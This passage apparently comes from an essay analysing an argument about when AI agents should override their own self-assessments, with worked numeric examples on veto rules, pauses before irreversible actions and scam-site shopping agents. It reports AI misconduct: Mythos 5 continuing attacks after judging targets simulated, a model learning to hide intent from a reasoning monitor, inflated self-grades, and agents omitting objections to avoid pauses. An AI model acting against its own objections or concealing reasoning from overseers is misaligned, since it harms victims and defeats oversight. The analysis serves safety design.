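The self-assessment approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones, so it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. The veto would leave only the 39 conclusions in the first row, and the agent's score would fall from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

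The self-assessment does so badly in these disagreements because the agent resists only when its signal is present, and the signal usually accompanies sound reasoning. The self-assessment is therefore most likely to be wrong when the agent disagrees with it, and its overall accuracy of 92% does not show how accurate it is in those cases.

Lasonen-Aarnio's view suggests a second objection, that an agent which disregards its own judgment has a bad disposition even if it happens to do well. But she traces the fault to disregarding such judgments indiscriminately, and this agent is selective. Among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, it keeps 57 of the 60 well-founded ones and only 44 of the 880 ill-founded ones.

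The example shows that it can be right to override a generally reliable self-assessment. How often it is right depends on numbers that Agolli chose for the example. If the signal also appeared in 11% of the ill-founded cases, instead of 5%, following it would score 95 − 99 = −4, which is worse than giving everything up.

The result is even more sensitive to the penalty for a mistake. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost two points instead of one, following the signal would score 95 − 90 = 5, while the veto would score 38 − 2 = 36. The veto is the better policy once the penalty for a mistake exceeds about 1.3 times the reward for a success. Agolli lists the equal weighting of successes and mistakes among his assumptions, but it matters a great deal to anyone applying the argument to dangerous actions.

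### Why a conflict doesn't show what to fix

In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and the agent has no other evidence. It correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. The conflict looks the same as the one over the software library, but here the agent should drop its conclusion.

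Counting such conflicts won't help developers tell the two kinds of agent apart. Agolli imagines two groups of 1,000 warned cases, with 100 well-founded conclusions in each group. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion and the agent keeps 140. In the first group, 95 of those 140 are well-founded, so the agent scores 50. In the second, only 45 are, so it scores −50. A veto brings both scores to zero, which lowers the first group's score and raises the second's, even though both groups have the same pattern of conflict.

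Training an agent to avoid conflicts has the same weakness. The agent may improve its conclusions, or its self-assessment may turn into what Agolli calls an "echo", which approves whatever the agent has decided. An echo removes every conflict but adds no information. An agent that gets better at spotting its own errors may also have more conflicts for a while, until its conclusions improve too.

Agolli knows of no study that trains directly for agreement between a model's beliefs and its self-assessment, but he cites related failures. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When David Africa and Hans Ting rewarded models according to the grades they gave themselves, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model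 against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide its intent.

### Comparative authority

Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a rule he calls Comparative Authority. An agent that keeps a conclusion its self-assessment rejects should scrutinise the conclusion but need not withdraw it. Developers should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if they have evidence that this helps the agent tell sound reasoning from unsound among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. They should also give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to the agent's track record, while preserving its independent checks so that it doesn't just repeat the agent's conclusions.

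In the worked example, suppose that the agent must decide whether to report each conclusion to other investigators, with the same points for sound and unsound reports as before. It can first check a conclusion, which deducts 0.2 points but reveals whether the reasoning was sound, so it can withhold the unsound ones. For the 101 conclusions that the agent disputed in its self-assessment, reporting without checking scores 57 − 44 = 13, while checking them all scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 that it approved, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent's self-criticism is therefore useful for choosing which conclusions to check, even though it shouldn't decide what the agent believes.

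All this assumes that the agent really has two conflicting attitudes. A model that writes "the function can be exploited" and later writes that its analysis doesn't justify that conclusion may only have responded to two different prompts. Agolli suggests testing this with two separate interventions. If the agent does have both attitudes, changing the internal signal should change which conclusions it keeps but not its self-assessment, and changing the evaluator's record should change its self-assessment but not the conclusions that a strong signal supports. He adds that even if the model fails this test, developers would still have to decide which of two conflicting outputs should prevail.

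### From belief to harmful action

An agent that pays a site it has called a scam isn't epistemically akratic, because its judgment conflicts with an action, not a belief. Agolli draws this distinction himself, writing that even when an agent is right to keep a belief, a warning may give it a decisive reason to seek verification or put off an irreversible step. So his argument doesn't justify an agent in acting against its own objections.

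The case for deference is stronger for actions than for beliefs, partly because a wrong action can do more harm. Malicious code that strangers have installed needs correcting immediately, whereas a false belief that the agent holds privately can wait. In the worked example, the veto became the better policy once a mistake did 1.3 times as much harm as a success did good, and a harmful action can easily exceed that ratio.

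The argument for resisting also works only if some signal tracks whether resistance is justified. Agolli's argument echoes Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, a student who acts on good reasons that she has failed to put into words. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 had such reasons for continuing its attacks. It became more willing to continue as it took more steps, and those steps contained no information about whether its victims were real.

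Shopping agents are a harder case, because whether they go ahead with a purchase does carry some information about whether the site is a scam. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed every task on the legitimate *ScamWorld* sites, but only 35% of the scam tasks, or about 132 of 377. Suppose a veto blocked every purchase on a site that this model calls a scam when asked. If the model recognises 95% of the scam sites it fell for, which is the average for all six models, the veto would stop about 125 frauds. It would also block honest purchases on about three of the 53 legitimate sites, because the model wrongly calls 6% of them scams. About 125 of the 128 purchases it stopped would therefore be frauds.

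Now suppose the same agent visits 10,000 sites, of which 10 are scams. The veto would stop about three frauds and block about 600 honest purchases. Only about one in 200 blocked purchases would be a fraud, even though the model's judgment is as accurate as before. This is a practical example of Agolli's point about disagreement, though here the effect comes from the mix of sites and requires no hidden signal.

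Blocking 600 purchases to prevent three frauds would make the agent useless to most people. Pausing to ask the user about 6% of purchases might be acceptable, especially if the agent asks only about large or irreversible ones. These figures use judgments the model gave when asked directly. To judge a rule based on written conclusions, researchers would also have to count how often agents write such warnings on honest sites.

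A rule that agents must always obey their own conclusions would also make them act on bad ones. Before many of its attacks, Mythos 5 concluded that the target was simulated, and obeying that conclusion meant attacking. Instead, a written objection to a harmful or irreversible action should stop the agent until someone has checked it, but a written conclusion that the action is fine should give the agent no extra permission.

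The agent shouldn't do the checking alone, since it may argue its objection away. A person could do it, or a separate copy of the model that hasn't seen the history of the task. Anthropic gave such copies the output from Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, and the copies recognised far more signs of a real system than the agent had during the run.

Even a well-designed pause works only if an agent writes down its objection. In *ScamWorld*, a pause could have prevented at most 45% of the successful frauds, or 11% if the harness had read the agents' short messages but not their reasoning traces. The one-sentence warning prevented far more, because it also worked on agents that would otherwise have raised no concern.

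The pause could also lead agents to write down fewer objections. If developers train an agent with the pause in place and give no reward for a paused run, the agent gets more reward by leaving its objections out. Developers could avoid this by using the pause only after training, or by rewarding a justified pause as much as a finished task.
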